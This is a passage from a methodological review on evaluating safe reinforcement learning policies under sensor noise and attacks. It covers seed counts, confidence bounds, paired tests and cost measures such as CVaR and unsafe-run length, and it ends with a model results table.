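| Seeds | Episodes per policy | Standard error of mean cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 10.0 |

Running 200 times as many episodes barely changes the standard error, but doubling the number of seeds cuts it by 29%.

Treating the 250 episodes in the first row as independent would understate the standard error. Their combined standard deviation is about 22, so the usual formula gives $22/\sqrt{250} \approx 1.4$, less than a third of the true value. Liu and colleagues report standard deviations that combine episodes and seeds, so readers can't recover $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ from them. Publishing one mean per policy would solve this.

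The relative size of the two standard deviations depends on the algorithm. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) measured both kinds of variation on a real robot arm. For one type of policy, results from four training seeds varied no more than repeated tests of the same policy would. For another type, they varied more, mainly in whether the arm started moving at all.

Training a policy costs far more than testing it for one episode, which limits how far it makes sense to cut the number of episodes. If training takes as many simulator steps as $M$ episodes, and each policy goes through $K$ test conditions, the best use of a fixed number of steps is

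$$E = \frac{\sigma_{\text{ep}}}{\sigma_{\text{seed}}}\sqrt{\frac{M}{K}}.$$

Liu and colleagues trained each Car-Circle policy for 4 million steps, or about 13,300 episodes of 300 steps. The formula gives 48 episodes per condition for the 23 conditions of the minimum set and the invented standard deviations, so their choice of 50 looks about right.

Tasks with random layouts add another source of error. If an evaluator tests every policy on the same 50 layouts, the results partly depend on those layouts, and training more seeds doesn't change that. This error largely cancels out when comparing policies on the same layouts, but not when estimating how a policy will perform on new ones.

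### How many seeds does a comparison need?

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\Delta$ between two algorithms at the usual 5% significance level, each algorithm needs about

$$S = \frac{15.7\,V}{\Delta^2}, \qquad V = \sigma_{\text{seed}}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{ep}}^2}{E}$$

seeds. *What Broke & Why* (2026) applies this calculation to reinforcement learning for language models. With a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between seeds, a 5-point gain needs 16 seeds per method and a 2-point gain needs 99. Halving the difference quadruples the number of seeds.

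In the invented example, $V$ is 108, so detecting a difference of 10 in mean cost takes 17 seeds per algorithm, and detecting a difference of 5 takes 68. With five seeds, an evaluator could reliably detect only differences of at least about 18. The minimum would be slightly higher in practice because the formula assumes that the evaluator knows $V$.

Some differences under attack are much larger than that. On Car-Run, the maximum-cost attack caused a mean cost of 184 in ordinary policies and almost none in adversarially trained ones. Five seeds are plenty for that comparison, but too few to rank methods whose costs differ by one or two.

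Pass-or-fail verdicts require more seeds than averages do. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, trained 60 agents in a small grid world and tested each finished agent three more times to separate the effects of training seeds, maps and chance during testing. About ten seeds per method were enough to detect a 10-point difference in final success rate. Detecting the same difference in a pass-or-fail verdict on whether the agent had learned the task would take about a hundred, because 76% of the variation in that verdict came from chance during testing.

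The grid world had no safety costs, so these numbers don't carry over directly. But "safe" and "unsafe" are also yes-or-no verdicts, and in CRAX many of these verdicts depended on overshoots of less than 2. Comparing mean costs and their intervals gives an evaluator more information from the same policies.

### CRAX's seed study

To measure how much extra seeds help in safe reinforcement learning, Tomilin and colleagues trained all eight of their algorithms with 20 seeds on the easiest level of each CRAX task. They then calculated the 95% confidence interval for the final score from different numbers of seeds. Averaged over algorithms, tasks, reward and cost, the half-width of the interval was about 90% of the mean with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. Further seeds narrowed the interval slowly, and the team chose ten for its main experiments.

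The curve's steep drop comes mostly from the statistics of very small samples and would appear with almost any algorithm, so it doesn't show that five seeds are enough. For any normally distributed score, the standard 95% interval has a half-width of 9.0 standard deviations with two runs, 2.5 with three, 1.2 with five and 0.7 with ten.

The half-width at five seeds implies a standard deviation of about 18% of the mean. With that standard deviation, the formula above implies that detecting a 20% difference between two algorithms would take 13 seeds per algorithm, and detecting a 10% difference would take about 50.

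The half-width also varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. With ten seeds, it was about 5% on Point Goal and Point Circle but about 30% on Point Push, Spider Lift and Walker Pathway. On Point Push and the Reach task, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first three runs happened to give similar results. A narrow interval from three seeds is therefore weak evidence that a task is stable.

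Tomilin and colleagues trained and tested with exact sensors, and nobody seems to have published an equivalent study with perturbed observations. Results could easily vary more between seeds under noise, because policies with the same near-zero cost without noise may keep different margins below the speed limit.

An evaluator therefore needs to estimate $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ under the perturbation itself. A pilot with five policies gives a first estimate of $\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2$ as the variance of the five mean costs minus $\sigma_{\text{ep}}^2/E$. But this estimate is rough. For normally distributed scores, the true standard deviation could plausibly be 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured one, so the comparison might need eight times as many seeds as the pilot suggests. The spread should also be expressed in units of cost, because a percentage of the mean can be enormous for a policy whose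 cost is almost zero.

### When some training runs fail completely

Averages over a few seeds are particularly unreliable when training either works or fails. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) reports such a case in MountainCar, a simple task where a car must climb a hill. The same algorithm averaged −178.6 over three seeds and −144.9 over ten. Each run either solved the task and scored about −130, or failed and scored exactly −200. Two of the first three runs failed.

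Something similar could happen with safety under perturbed observations. If one training run in five produces a policy that becomes unsafe under noise, an evaluator with five seeds has a 33% chance of seeing no such policy. With ten seeds, the chance is 11%.

According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Agarwal and colleagues found in 2021 that comparing average scores from only five runs per Atari game made useless changes look beneficial about half the time. We should expect this without an interval or a test, because one of two equally good algorithms will always score higher. Agarwal and colleagues recommended reporting intervals and the *interquartile mean*, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the runs before averaging.

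Reporting intervals is good advice for safety too, but reporting the interquartile mean isn't. If five policies have mean costs of 2, 3, 3, 4 and 88, the ordinary mean is 20 and the interquartile mean is about 3.3. With a threshold of 5, the interquartile mean would be within the limit even though one policy far exceeds it. It is safer to report the ordinary mean and plot every seed.

In at least some fields, many researchers still report single runs. *SoK* (2026) reviewed 66 papers that apply deep reinforcement learning to cybersecurity, and 38 of them didn't discuss multiple training runs or variance.

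### How many episodes certify one policy?

A buyer who will install one particular policy needs to know instead how often that policy fails. The *Clopper–Pearson* method gives an upper bound on the failure rate using only the number of failures in $N$ independent episodes. The bound is the failure rate at which the probability of observing that many failures or fewer is exactly $\delta$, and at any higher rate this probability is smaller.

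With no failures, the calculation is short. A policy with failure rate $p$ gets through $N$ episodes with probability $(1-p)^N$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ gives

$$p_{\max} = 1 - \delta^{1/N}.$$

At 90% confidence ($\delta = 0.1$), 45 episodes without a failure bring the bound just below 5%. GS and colleagues calculated that the same certificate requires 77 episodes if one fails, 184 if five fail and 306 if ten fail. The observed failure rate always has to be well below 5%.

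Testing several noise settings gives the policy several chances to pass by luck. GS and colleagues therefore split the 10% error probability equally among the nine combinations of observation and action noise tested for each noise type. With $\delta = 0.1/9$, each setting needs 88 failure-free episodes instead of 45. They apply this correction separately to each of three noise types, so the chance of at least one wrong certificate for a policy could still approach 30%. They run enough episodes that correcting for all the settings together would hardly change the bounds.

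Running 10,000 episodes per setting gives very tight bounds on the failure rate. On PointGoal without noise, the TRPO-Lagrangian policy failed in 2.87% of episodes, with an upper bound of 3.28%. Episodes counted as failures if they incurred excessive cost or the task was not completed.

GS and colleagues trained only one seed per algorithm on each task. Their bounds apply only to those trained policies, so they are useful to someone buying one of the policies but can't rank the algorithms. On PointGoal with Gaussian observation noise of 0.05, the PPO-Lagrangian policy clearly failed more often than the TRPO-Lagrangian policy, but new training seeds might reverse that order. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) similarly notes for robot arms that an interval from one policy's trials doesn't measure the variation between training seeds.

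This design was also an inefficient way to rank algorithms. If an episode lasts 1,000 steps, 10,000 test episodes take 10 million steps, as many as GS and colleagues used to train each policy. They could have trained another seed with the steps used to test each noise setting. In the invented example, testing one policy for 10,000 episodes gives a standard error of 10, while testing five policies for 50 episodes each gives 4.6.

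The Clopper–Pearson calculation also works for training seeds if each policy counts as one trial. If ten out of ten policies are safe under noise, the 90% upper bound on the share of unsafe training runs is still 21%. Getting the bound below 5% would take 45 safe policies out of 45.

### A reward bound that tells the buyer nothing

GS and colleagues also give a lower bound on each policy's mean reward, using *Hoeffding's inequality*. If every episode's reward lies between $a$ and $b$, then with confidence $1-\delta$ the true mean $\mu$ satisfies

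$$\mu \ge \hat{\mu} - (b-a)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}},$$

where $\hat{\mu}$ is the measured mean. The inequality holds for any distribution within the range, but it ignores how much the rewards actually vary.

On PointGoal, the PPO policy had a mean reward of 26.45 and a lower bound of −273.5 with action noise of 0.05 and exact observations. The PPO-Lagrangian policy under heavy noise had a mean of 0.62 and a lower bound of −299.4. Both bounds are about 300 points below the measured means, even though the first policy did the task well and the second had almost stopped reaching the goal.

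The margin of 300 implies that $b - a$ was 20,000. With that range, reducing the margin to 1 would take about 900 million episodes. A range of 100 would have given a margin of 1.5, but the evaluator would have to show that no episode can fall outside that range. On Ant Velocity, where the mean reward was 2,881, a margin of 300 is tolerable.

The bounds on mean cost, calculated the same way, had a margin of 15. The TRPO-Lagrangian policy on PointGoal had a measured mean cost of 29.3, so its true mean is bounded below 44. This bound is somewhat useful but too loose to check a threshold near 29. For most purposes, a standard error would be more informative. If episode rewards have a standard deviation of 20, the standard error over 10,000 episodes is 0.2, though an interval based on it is approximate and lacks Hoeffding's guarantee.

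### Pairing seeds, start states and noise

Sharing training seeds between two methods can reduce the error in the estimated difference between them, just as matching test episodes does. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) shows that the gain depends on the correlation between the two methods' results on the same seed. Pairing has no effect on the error if the results are uncorrelated and increases it if they are negatively correlated.

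In an economic simulator, Sharma found correlations of 0.68 to 0.99 between two methods run on the same 22 seeds. But the methods were almost identical, since one only had an additional policy option. The closest equivalent in safe reinforcement learning is comparing an algorithm with and without a defence. Different algorithms that share a seed may start from the same network weights and then learn quite different behaviour.

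Training the same algorithm twice with the same seed may give different results. Tetteh and Fleming trained two sets of policies with the same effective configuration in MetaDrive. In the hardest setting, the two sets had four seeds in common, and on those seeds the share of episodes with a cost above 100 differed by 11.5 percentage points. Reveron-Fonseca, who trained small networks on one laptop processor, could reproduce each run's weights exactly. An evaluator can check reproducibility with one extra training run that repeats a seed.

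Pairing the test episodes is more dependable where the simulator can repeat its starting states. The evaluator can also repeat the noise sequence, so that the error at step 40 of episode 7 is the same for every policy. The benefit shrinks during an episode as different policies move the robot to different places. In a sweep over noise magnitudes, the evaluator can draw the noise once and multiply it by each magnitude, which makes the curve smoother. An attack's errors depend on the policy, so only the starting states and the random numbers in the attacker's search can match.

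Pairing episodes does little to improve a comparison between algorithms. In the invented example with five seeds and 50 episodes, the variance of each mean is 21.6, of which only 1.6 comes from episodes. Pairing is much more useful for measuring how much noise raises the cost of a given set of policies. The evaluator subtracts each policy's clean cost from its noisy cost and averages over the seeds. This removes cost differences between policies that appear in both conditions, so variation between episodes makes up a larger share of the remaining error.

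### Intervals and tests over seeds

The *bootstrap* is a common way to get an interval without assuming a normal distribution. The evaluator draws $S$ policies at random from the $S$ available, with replacement, and calculates their mean cost. After the evaluator does this 10,000 times, the middle 95% of the means form the interval. The evaluator must draw whole policies, because drawing from the pooled episodes would repeat the mistake of treating episodes as independent.

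Tetteh and Fleming drew seeds in this way to compare PPO-Lagrangian with their own method, which adds a reward bonus from a vision-language model. In the hardest MetaDrive setting, with ten seeds per method, the share of episodes with a cost above 100 was 31.6% for PPO-Lagrangian and 19.4% for their method. The 95% interval for the reduction was 3.2 to 21.8 percentage points. Retraining whole sets of policies with an unchanged configuration moved this share by 7 to 8 points, so Tetteh and Fleming sensibly trust the direction of the effect more than its size. Even the direction may be less certain than the interval suggests, because *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) tested a method with the same name as theirs in that setting and found no clear benefit.

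With very few seeds, bootstrap intervals are too narrow. For five seeds, the interval is about 63% as wide as the standard small-sample interval, and it cannot extend beyond the results of the best and worst policies in the sample.

An exact *sign-flip test* is a good alternative for paired seeds. If two algorithms are equally good, the difference on each seed is as likely to be positive as negative. The test tries every combination of signs and counts how often the average difference is at least as large, in absolute value, as the observed one. Five seeds give 32 combinations, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is $2/32 = 0.0625$. At least six paired seeds are therefore needed to reach the 5% level, because five cannot reach it even if the same algorithm wins on all of them.

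Testing more conditions requires more seeds. Holm's correction, which Reveron-Fonseca uses with the sign-flip test, sorts the $m$ p-values and compares the smallest with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$ and so on, until one exceeds its threshold. For two algorithms in 23 conditions, the smallest p-value must be below 0.0022. This needs at least ten paired seeds, which give a minimum p-value of 0.00195. Comparing every pair among five algorithms in the 23 conditions makes 230 tests, which need at least 14 seeds for any result to be significant.

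Evaluators can avoid most of this by fixing one or two main comparisons before testing, including the algorithms, the perturbation, its magnitude and the measure. They then correct for multiple comparisons only across those and label everything else exploratory. Reveron-Fonseca did this and also kept a set of new maps unopened until the analysis plan was final.

### Do rigorous benchmarks cost too much?

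Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that reliable rankings often require too much compute. They ran each of eight algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 classic tasks and treated the results as the ground truth. They then drew smaller samples and checked how often bootstrap intervals missed the ground truth. When every task had equal weight, the intervals became reliable only at around 50 to 100 seeds per algorithm and task. Identifying the best algorithm could take hundreds or thousands of seeds.

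These numbers apply to an ambitious goal, ranking eight algorithms over many tasks at once. Correcting for 112 algorithm-task pairs also pushed the ends of each interval far into the tails, where the bootstrap is least reliable. With 10,000 draws, each end depended on roughly the two most extreme draws. Jordan and colleagues found that fewer seeds suffice when the algorithms perform very differently. A single planned comparison with a large expected effect should need far fewer than a hundred seeds.

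Faster simulators only partly solve the problem of long training times. The CRAX evaluation took two weeks, mostly with ten seeds, and would take about 20 weeks with a hundred or nearly four years with a thousand. A narrower study could use many seeds in much less time. Ordinary PPO trains on the Reach task in 13 minutes, and at that speed, training two algorithms with a hundred seeds each would take less than two days. Testing clean-trained policies under more kinds of noise requires no further training, but matched tests do.

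Jordan and colleagues recommend supplementing rankings with experiments on why an algorithm works, which can be informative with fewer runs. For Car-Run, an evaluator could train the same algorithm with several lower speed limits, then test every policy under the same sensor errors and score them all against the original limit. If the car is vulnerable because it drives close to the limit, its cost under noise should drop sharply as the training limit falls. A handful of seeds would be enough to show a drop from 184 to almost nothing.

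## How should constraint violations be reported?

Training more policies makes the estimate of mean cost more precise, but two policies with the same mean cost can be dangerous in very different ways. Suppose two cars each drive ten episodes of the Circle task with noisy sensors, where an episode lasts up to 300 steps and the cost threshold is $d = 25$.

| Car | Cost of each episode | Total |
|---|---|---|
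| Steady | 20, 22, 22, 23, 24, 24, 25, 26, 26, 28 | 240 |
| Erratic | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 90, 150 | 240 |

The steady car crosses the line repeatedly throughout every episode but never stays outside for more than 5 steps at a time. The erratic car doesn't cross the line in eight episodes. In the other two, it crosses after 30 steps and stays outside until the episode ends early, at step 120 in one and step 180 in the other. With exact sensors, the mean costs were 22 for the steady car and 1 for the erratic one.

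In the formulas below, $C_i$ is the cost of episode $i$, $T_i$ is its number of steps, $L_i$ is its longest unbroken run of unsafe steps, and $N$ is the number of episodes. $C_{(1)}$ is the highest cost, $C_{(2)}$ the next highest, and so on.

| Measure | Formula | Steady | Erratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean episode cost | $\bar{C} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i C_i$ | 24 | 24 |
| Episode violation rate | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[C_i > d]$ | 30% | 20% |
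| Mean excess over $d$ | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \max(0,\, C_i - d)$ | 0.5 | 19 |
| Conditional value at risk, worst 20% | $\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} C_{(i)}$, with $m = 0.2N$ | 27 | 120 |
| Per-step violation rate | $\sum_i C_i \,/\, \sum_i T_i$ | 8.0% | 8.9% |
| Longest unsafe run | $\max_i L_i$ | 5 | 150 |
| Change from clean evaluation | $\bar{C} - \bar{C}_{\text{clean}}$ | +2 | +23 |

The two cars have the same mean cost, and the erratic car looks better on the episode violation rate. It looks worse on every other measure, sometimes by a factor of thirty or more.

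### What each measure leaves out

Mean episode cost belongs in every results table because it is the quantity that the constraint limits. Both cars satisfy the constraint.

The episode violation rate counts a cost of 26 and a cost of 150 the same. It can also be high for a policy that meets the constraint, because many individual episodes can exceed the threshold when the mean cost is equal to it. A second, higher threshold helps separate small overshoots from large ones. Tetteh and Fleming report the share of episodes with a cost above $4d$ alongside the ordinary violation rate. In the invented car example, that share is 0% for the steady car and 10% for the erratic car.

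The mean cost and the violation rate can also change by very different amounts in real data. In the CarGoal task of GS and colleagues, Gaussian observation noise of 0.05 raised the mean cost of a TRPO-Lagrangian policy by 28%, from 28.9 to 37.0. The share of episodes with a cost above 100 rose nearly fivefold, from 3.0% to 14.2%.

Mean excess measures how far episodes go over the threshold. It differs from the excess of the mean, $\max(0, \bar{C} - d)$, which is zero for both cars because episodes under the threshold offset those over it. Mean excess still doesn't distinguish one episode 190 over the threshold from ten that are each 19 over.

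Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst share of episodes. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) reports it for the worst half. On the Goal task with a point robot and exact sensors, policies trained with CPO had a mean cost of 42.6 and a CVaR of 85.2. Because the CVaR is twice the mean, the better half of the episodes had essentially no cost. SAC-Lagrangian had a higher mean cost of 57.1 but a slightly lower CVaR of 83.0, and its better half still averaged a cost of about 31 per episode. CPO therefore does better on the mean but slightly worse on CVaR, although three seeds with ten test episodes each are too few to trust so small a gap in CVaR.

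Some papers write the CVaR level for the worst tenth of episodes as 0.1 and others as 0.9, so it is safer to write "worst 10%". The evaluator must also state whether the worst episodes come from each policy separately or from all policies pooled. Suppose nine policies have a cost of 10 in every episode and a tenth has a cost of 200. The pooled worst 10% has a mean of 200, but averaging the worst 10% of each policy gives 29. The pooled figure reveals the bad policy, while the average is well above the typical policy's 10 and far below the bad policy's 200. Plotting one point per policy avoids the problem.

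The change in cost from clean to perturbed evaluation isolates the effect of the perturbation but doesn't show how unsafe the policy was to begin with. A policy that was already unsafe with exact sensors may have little room to get worse, so its small increase in cost can look like robustness. Evaluators should report the clean and perturbed costs alongside the difference.

### How long does the robot stay unsafe?

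When harm builds up over consecutive unsafe steps, the longest unsafe run is a better measure than the total. For example, a motor may overheat if it runs slightly too fast for 25 steps in a row, but may stay cool if those steps are spread out.

Eckel and colleagues designed a version of this measure for training. For each batch of training episodes, they compute

$$\max_{i \in \text{batch}} \frac{L_i}{T_i},$$

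the longest run as a share of its episode. They split training into thirds and, within each third, average the worst tenth of the batches. Their aim is to compare how dangerously algorithms explore, which total cost shows only roughly.

The measure needs changes before it can score finished policies. In Eckel and colleagues' experiments, the on-policy algorithms, including TRPO-Lagrangian, collected at least ten episodes per batch, while the off-policy algorithms collected one. The maximum over ten episodes tends to be higher than the value for a single episode, even if the same policy produced them all. In the first third of training on the task with a one-legged hopping robot, TRPO-Lagrangian scored 0.85 and SAC-LB, an off-policy method, scored 0.76. Eckel and colleagues conclude that SAC-LB explored more safely there, but the difference in batch size might explain much of the gap.

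The longest unsafe run can't replace total cost, because a short run can also come from a policy that ignores the hazard. In a small custom navigation task, TRPO-Lagrangian learned to cut straight through the forbidden region. Because the crossing was quick, its score for unsafe runs in the last two thirds of training was 0.22, the lowest of the five algorithms, but its final cost was 9.4 against a threshold of 5. SAC-LB had a worse score for unsafe runs but a final cost of only 0.5.

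For trained policies, the evaluator can report the mean and maximum of $L_i$ in steps or seconds. Dividing by episode length would give the same score to 5 unsafe steps in a 10-step episode and 500 in a 1,000-step episode. The maximum tends to grow with the number of episodes, so every algorithm needs to be tested on the same number.

### Episodes that end early

Episode cost is the per-step violation rate multiplied by the number of steps, so it can fall when episodes end early, even if a larger share of steps is unsafe. This happened when Fan and colleagues attacked a DroneCircle policy, whose mean cost fell at the larger error bounds while its share of unsafe steps grew. At the largest bound, 26.4% of steps were unsafe, which would give a cost of about 79 over a full 300-step episode, but 94% of episodes ended early.

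These figures also imply that the drone lost at least a fifth of its flying time at a bound of 0.10. At a bound of 0.05, a cost of 54.8 over at most 300 steps means that at least 18.3% of steps were unsafe. The per-step rate was still rising with the bound, so it was above 18.3% at 0.10. A cost of 43.2 at that bound therefore implies a mean episode length below 236 steps, out of a possible 300.

The per-step violation rate corrects for lost steps, but it pools all steps, so short episodes have little effect on it. The erratic car was unsafe for 75% of the steps in one of its two bad episodes and 83% in the other. The average of its ten per-episode rates is 15.8%, but its pooled rate is 8.9%. The per-step rate also doesn't count the crash itself, so a robot that crashes after ten safe steps has a rate of zero.

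In Fan and colleagues' MetaDrive driving task, a step has a cost of 1 only if the car exceeds 10 km/h. Collisions and leaving the road end the episode but add no cost, so a car that crashes immediately at low speed gets a perfect safety score on every measure in the table above. Fan and colleagues record these events separately, which is essential in a task like this. A results table should give the share of episodes that end early and, if the simulator logs it, the cause.

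Another remedy is to count the lost steps as unsafe, as Fan and colleagues did for their wheeled robot. Under their main attack, the median segment lasted 93 of 300 steps, so the 207 lost steps alone give a segment of that length a cost of 69%. The reported mean cost of 65.2% therefore mostly measures how soon the robot left the track. That is reasonable when leaving the track is itself the accident, but readers also need the share of driven steps in which the robot broke a speed or turning limit.

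### When failing the task looks like safety

A robot can also seem safe because it no longer does its task. On CarGoal, PPO's violation rate fell below PPO-Lagrangian's under noise, but by then both cars were failing the task in most episodes.

To catch such cases, GS and colleagues count an episode $\tau$ as a failure if either problem occurs:

$$F(\tau) = \mathbf{1}\big[\text{goal not achieved, or } C(\tau) > d\big].$$

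The reliability score is 1 minus the share of episodes in which the policy either commits a cost violation or fails the task. Counting task failures stops a policy from passing by standing still. With exact sensors, PPO-Lagrangian would have met a 5% limit on cost violations in CarGoal, but it failed the task in 10% of episodes, and its combined failure rate was 14%.

The combined failure rate does not distinguish harmless failures from harmful ones. PPO-Lagrangian had a rate of 81% on Ant Velocity with exact sensors and 77% on CarGoal with uniform noise of 0.05. The ant nearly always did its task but exceeded the cost limit in 80% of episodes, while the car failed its task in 74% of episodes and exceeded the limit in only 15%. The measure also treats a cost of 101 the same as a cost of 900.

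The published rates contain enough information to separate the outcomes. The share of episodes with both problems is the task failure rate plus the violation rate minus the combined rate, and the other shares follow by subtraction. These are the results for CarGoal with a cost limit of 100, and "noise" means Gaussian observation noise of 0.05:

| Policy | Task done, within limit | Task done, over limit | Task failed, within limit | Task failed, over limit |
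|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, clean | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| PPO, noise | 26% | 4% | 60% | 10% |
| PPO-Lagrangian, clean | 86% | 4% | 10% | 0% |
| PPO-Lagrangian, noise | 14% | 3% | 67% | 16% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian, clean | 95% | 3% | 2% | 0% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian, noise | 26% | 5% | 60% | 9% |

In most of the combined failures under noise, the car failed its task but stayed within the cost limit. PPO and TRPO-Lagrangian, which behaved quite differently with exact sensors, became almost indistinguishable.

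PPO-Lagrangian did worse than PPO on both counts under noise, so the combined measure doesn't restore the ranking from the clean test. But neither policy was usable at this noise level, and each algorithm had only one training seed, so the result is poor evidence that ignoring cost makes a policy robust.

A yes-or-no test of task success also hides how much progress the agent made. TRPO-Lagrangian completed the task in 31% of noisy episodes, but its mean reward was −0.8, compared with 23.4 with exact sensors. A "completed" episode under noise probably involved much less progress than one with exact sensors, and so fewer chances to hit a hazard. Distance travelled or the number of goals reached would measure progress directly.

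Reward alone may not reveal an inactive robot either. In the hardest MetaDrive setting, Tetteh and Fleming's method cut the share of episodes with a cost above 100 by 12.2 percentage points, and mean reward also improved from −653 to −468. However, 28.6% of the method's episodes had no cost and a return below 20, compared with 5.2% for PPO-Lagrangian. Tetteh and Fleming acknowledge that less active policies may explain part of the lower cost. Without those episodes, the share with a cost above 100 is 33.3% for PPO-Lagrangian and 27.2% for their method, which halves the difference. This correction is rough, since the remaining episodes may have been easier or harder for one method than for the other, but it suggests that inactivity accounts for a large part of the gain.

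### Should failed policies be left out?

Liu and colleagues exclude methods that earn less than 30% of PPO-Lagrangian's clean reward. This rule removes 4 of the 42 method-task combinations in their main comparison. Three of the four had zero cost with exact sensors and under all three attacks in that comparison, so without the rule they would have ranked among the safest. Liu and colleagues keep the excluded results in the table, marked with a star, so readers can check the decision.

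The rule has three gaps. First, it uses only the clean reward, so it misses policies that stop working under attack. On Drone-Circle, the maximum-reward attack cut the ordinary policy's reward to 17% of its clean value. The policy's cost under that attack was 20.0, compared with 29.0 under the adaptive action-difference attack, which left the reward at 635. The table gives no episode lengths, so readers can't tell whether the lower cost came from the drone flying more safely or crashing sooner.

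The rule also applies to the average over seeds. On Ant-Run, policies that Liu and colleagues regularised with the maximum-cost attack had a mean clean reward of 383 with a standard deviation of 257, compared with 703 for the reference. Some seeds probably learned to run and others hardly moved, but the average passes. Dropping only the failed seeds would be worse, because it would make the training method look more reliable than it was.

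Finally, the cutoff is arbitrary. Raising it from 30% to 50% would exclude two more methods on Drone-Circle. One of them, adversarial training against the maximum-cost attack, earned 44% of the reference reward and is a method Liu and colleagues recommend.

A minimum reward is still useful as a warning. The evaluator should set it before testing, check it in clean evaluation and under every perturbation, and mark policies that fall below it without removing them. Where possible, the minimum should be based on task progress, since a robot can sometimes earn reward just by staying upright.

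### A model results table

The table below compares two invented algorithms, X and Y, at one noise level. Each algorithm has ten training seeds, and each policy runs for 50 episodes of at most 300 steps in each condition, with $d = 25$. Brackets show 95% intervals over seeds.

| Measure | X, clean | X, noise | Y, clean | Y, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 440 (428–452) | 412 (396–428) | 435 (421–449) | 150 (108–192) |
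| Mean episode cost | 18 (16–20) | 34 (28–40) | 17 (15–19) | 23 (17–29) |
| Change from clean | | +16 (11–21) | | +6 (0–12) |
| Policies with mean cost over $d$ | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Episode violation rate | 14% (10–18) | 48% (39–57) | 12% (8–16) | 34% (24–44) |
| Mean excess over $d$ | 2.1 (1.4–2.8) | 14 (10–18) | 1.6 (1.0–2.2) | 7 (4–10) |
| Mean of worst 10%, per policy | 44 (38–50) | 110 (88–132) | 40 (35–45) | 70 (54–86) |
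| Per-step violation rate | 6.0% (5.3–6.7) | 11.5% (9.5–13.5) | 5.7% (5.0–6.4) | 13.9% (11.0–16.8) |
| Mean longest unsafe run, steps | 4 (3–5) | 9 (7–11) | 4 (3–5) | 15 (11–19) |
| Episodes that end early | 0% | 3% (1–5) | 0% | 64% (52–76) |
| Mean episode length, steps | 300 | 296 (293–299) | 300 | 165 (135–195) |
| Task done, cost within $d$ | 85% (81–89) | 47% (38–56) | 86% (82–90) | 18% (10–26) |
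| Task failed, cost within $d$ | 1% (0–2) | 5% (2–8) | 2% (1–3) | 48% (37–59) |

If a paper reported only mean cost under noise, Y would appear safe, at 23, and X unsafe, at 34. Y also has the lower violation rate, excess and worst-case cost. But Y's episodes last little more than half as long as X's, and a slightly larger share of its steps are unsafe, though the intervals overlap. Y completes the task within the cost limit in only 18% of episodes.

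Whether X or Y is preferable depends on what ends the episodes early. If a safety switch stops the car, Y may do less harm than X, although Y is nearly useless. If the episodes end because the car hits a wall, Y is probably more dangerous than X. Researchers should therefore state in the caption what ends an episode and whether that event adds to the cost.

A published table would also name the perturbation and its magnitude in the column headings. If there are several noise levels or attacks, the main text can keep the rows for reward, mean cost, episode violation rate, per-step violation rate and early endings, and the other rows can go in an appendix. The evaluator should also release a file with one row per episode, giving the algorithm, training seed, condition, reward, cost, number of steps, longest unsafe run, task progress and reason for ending. Readers could then compute any of these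 measures, including the violation rate at a threshold they choose.
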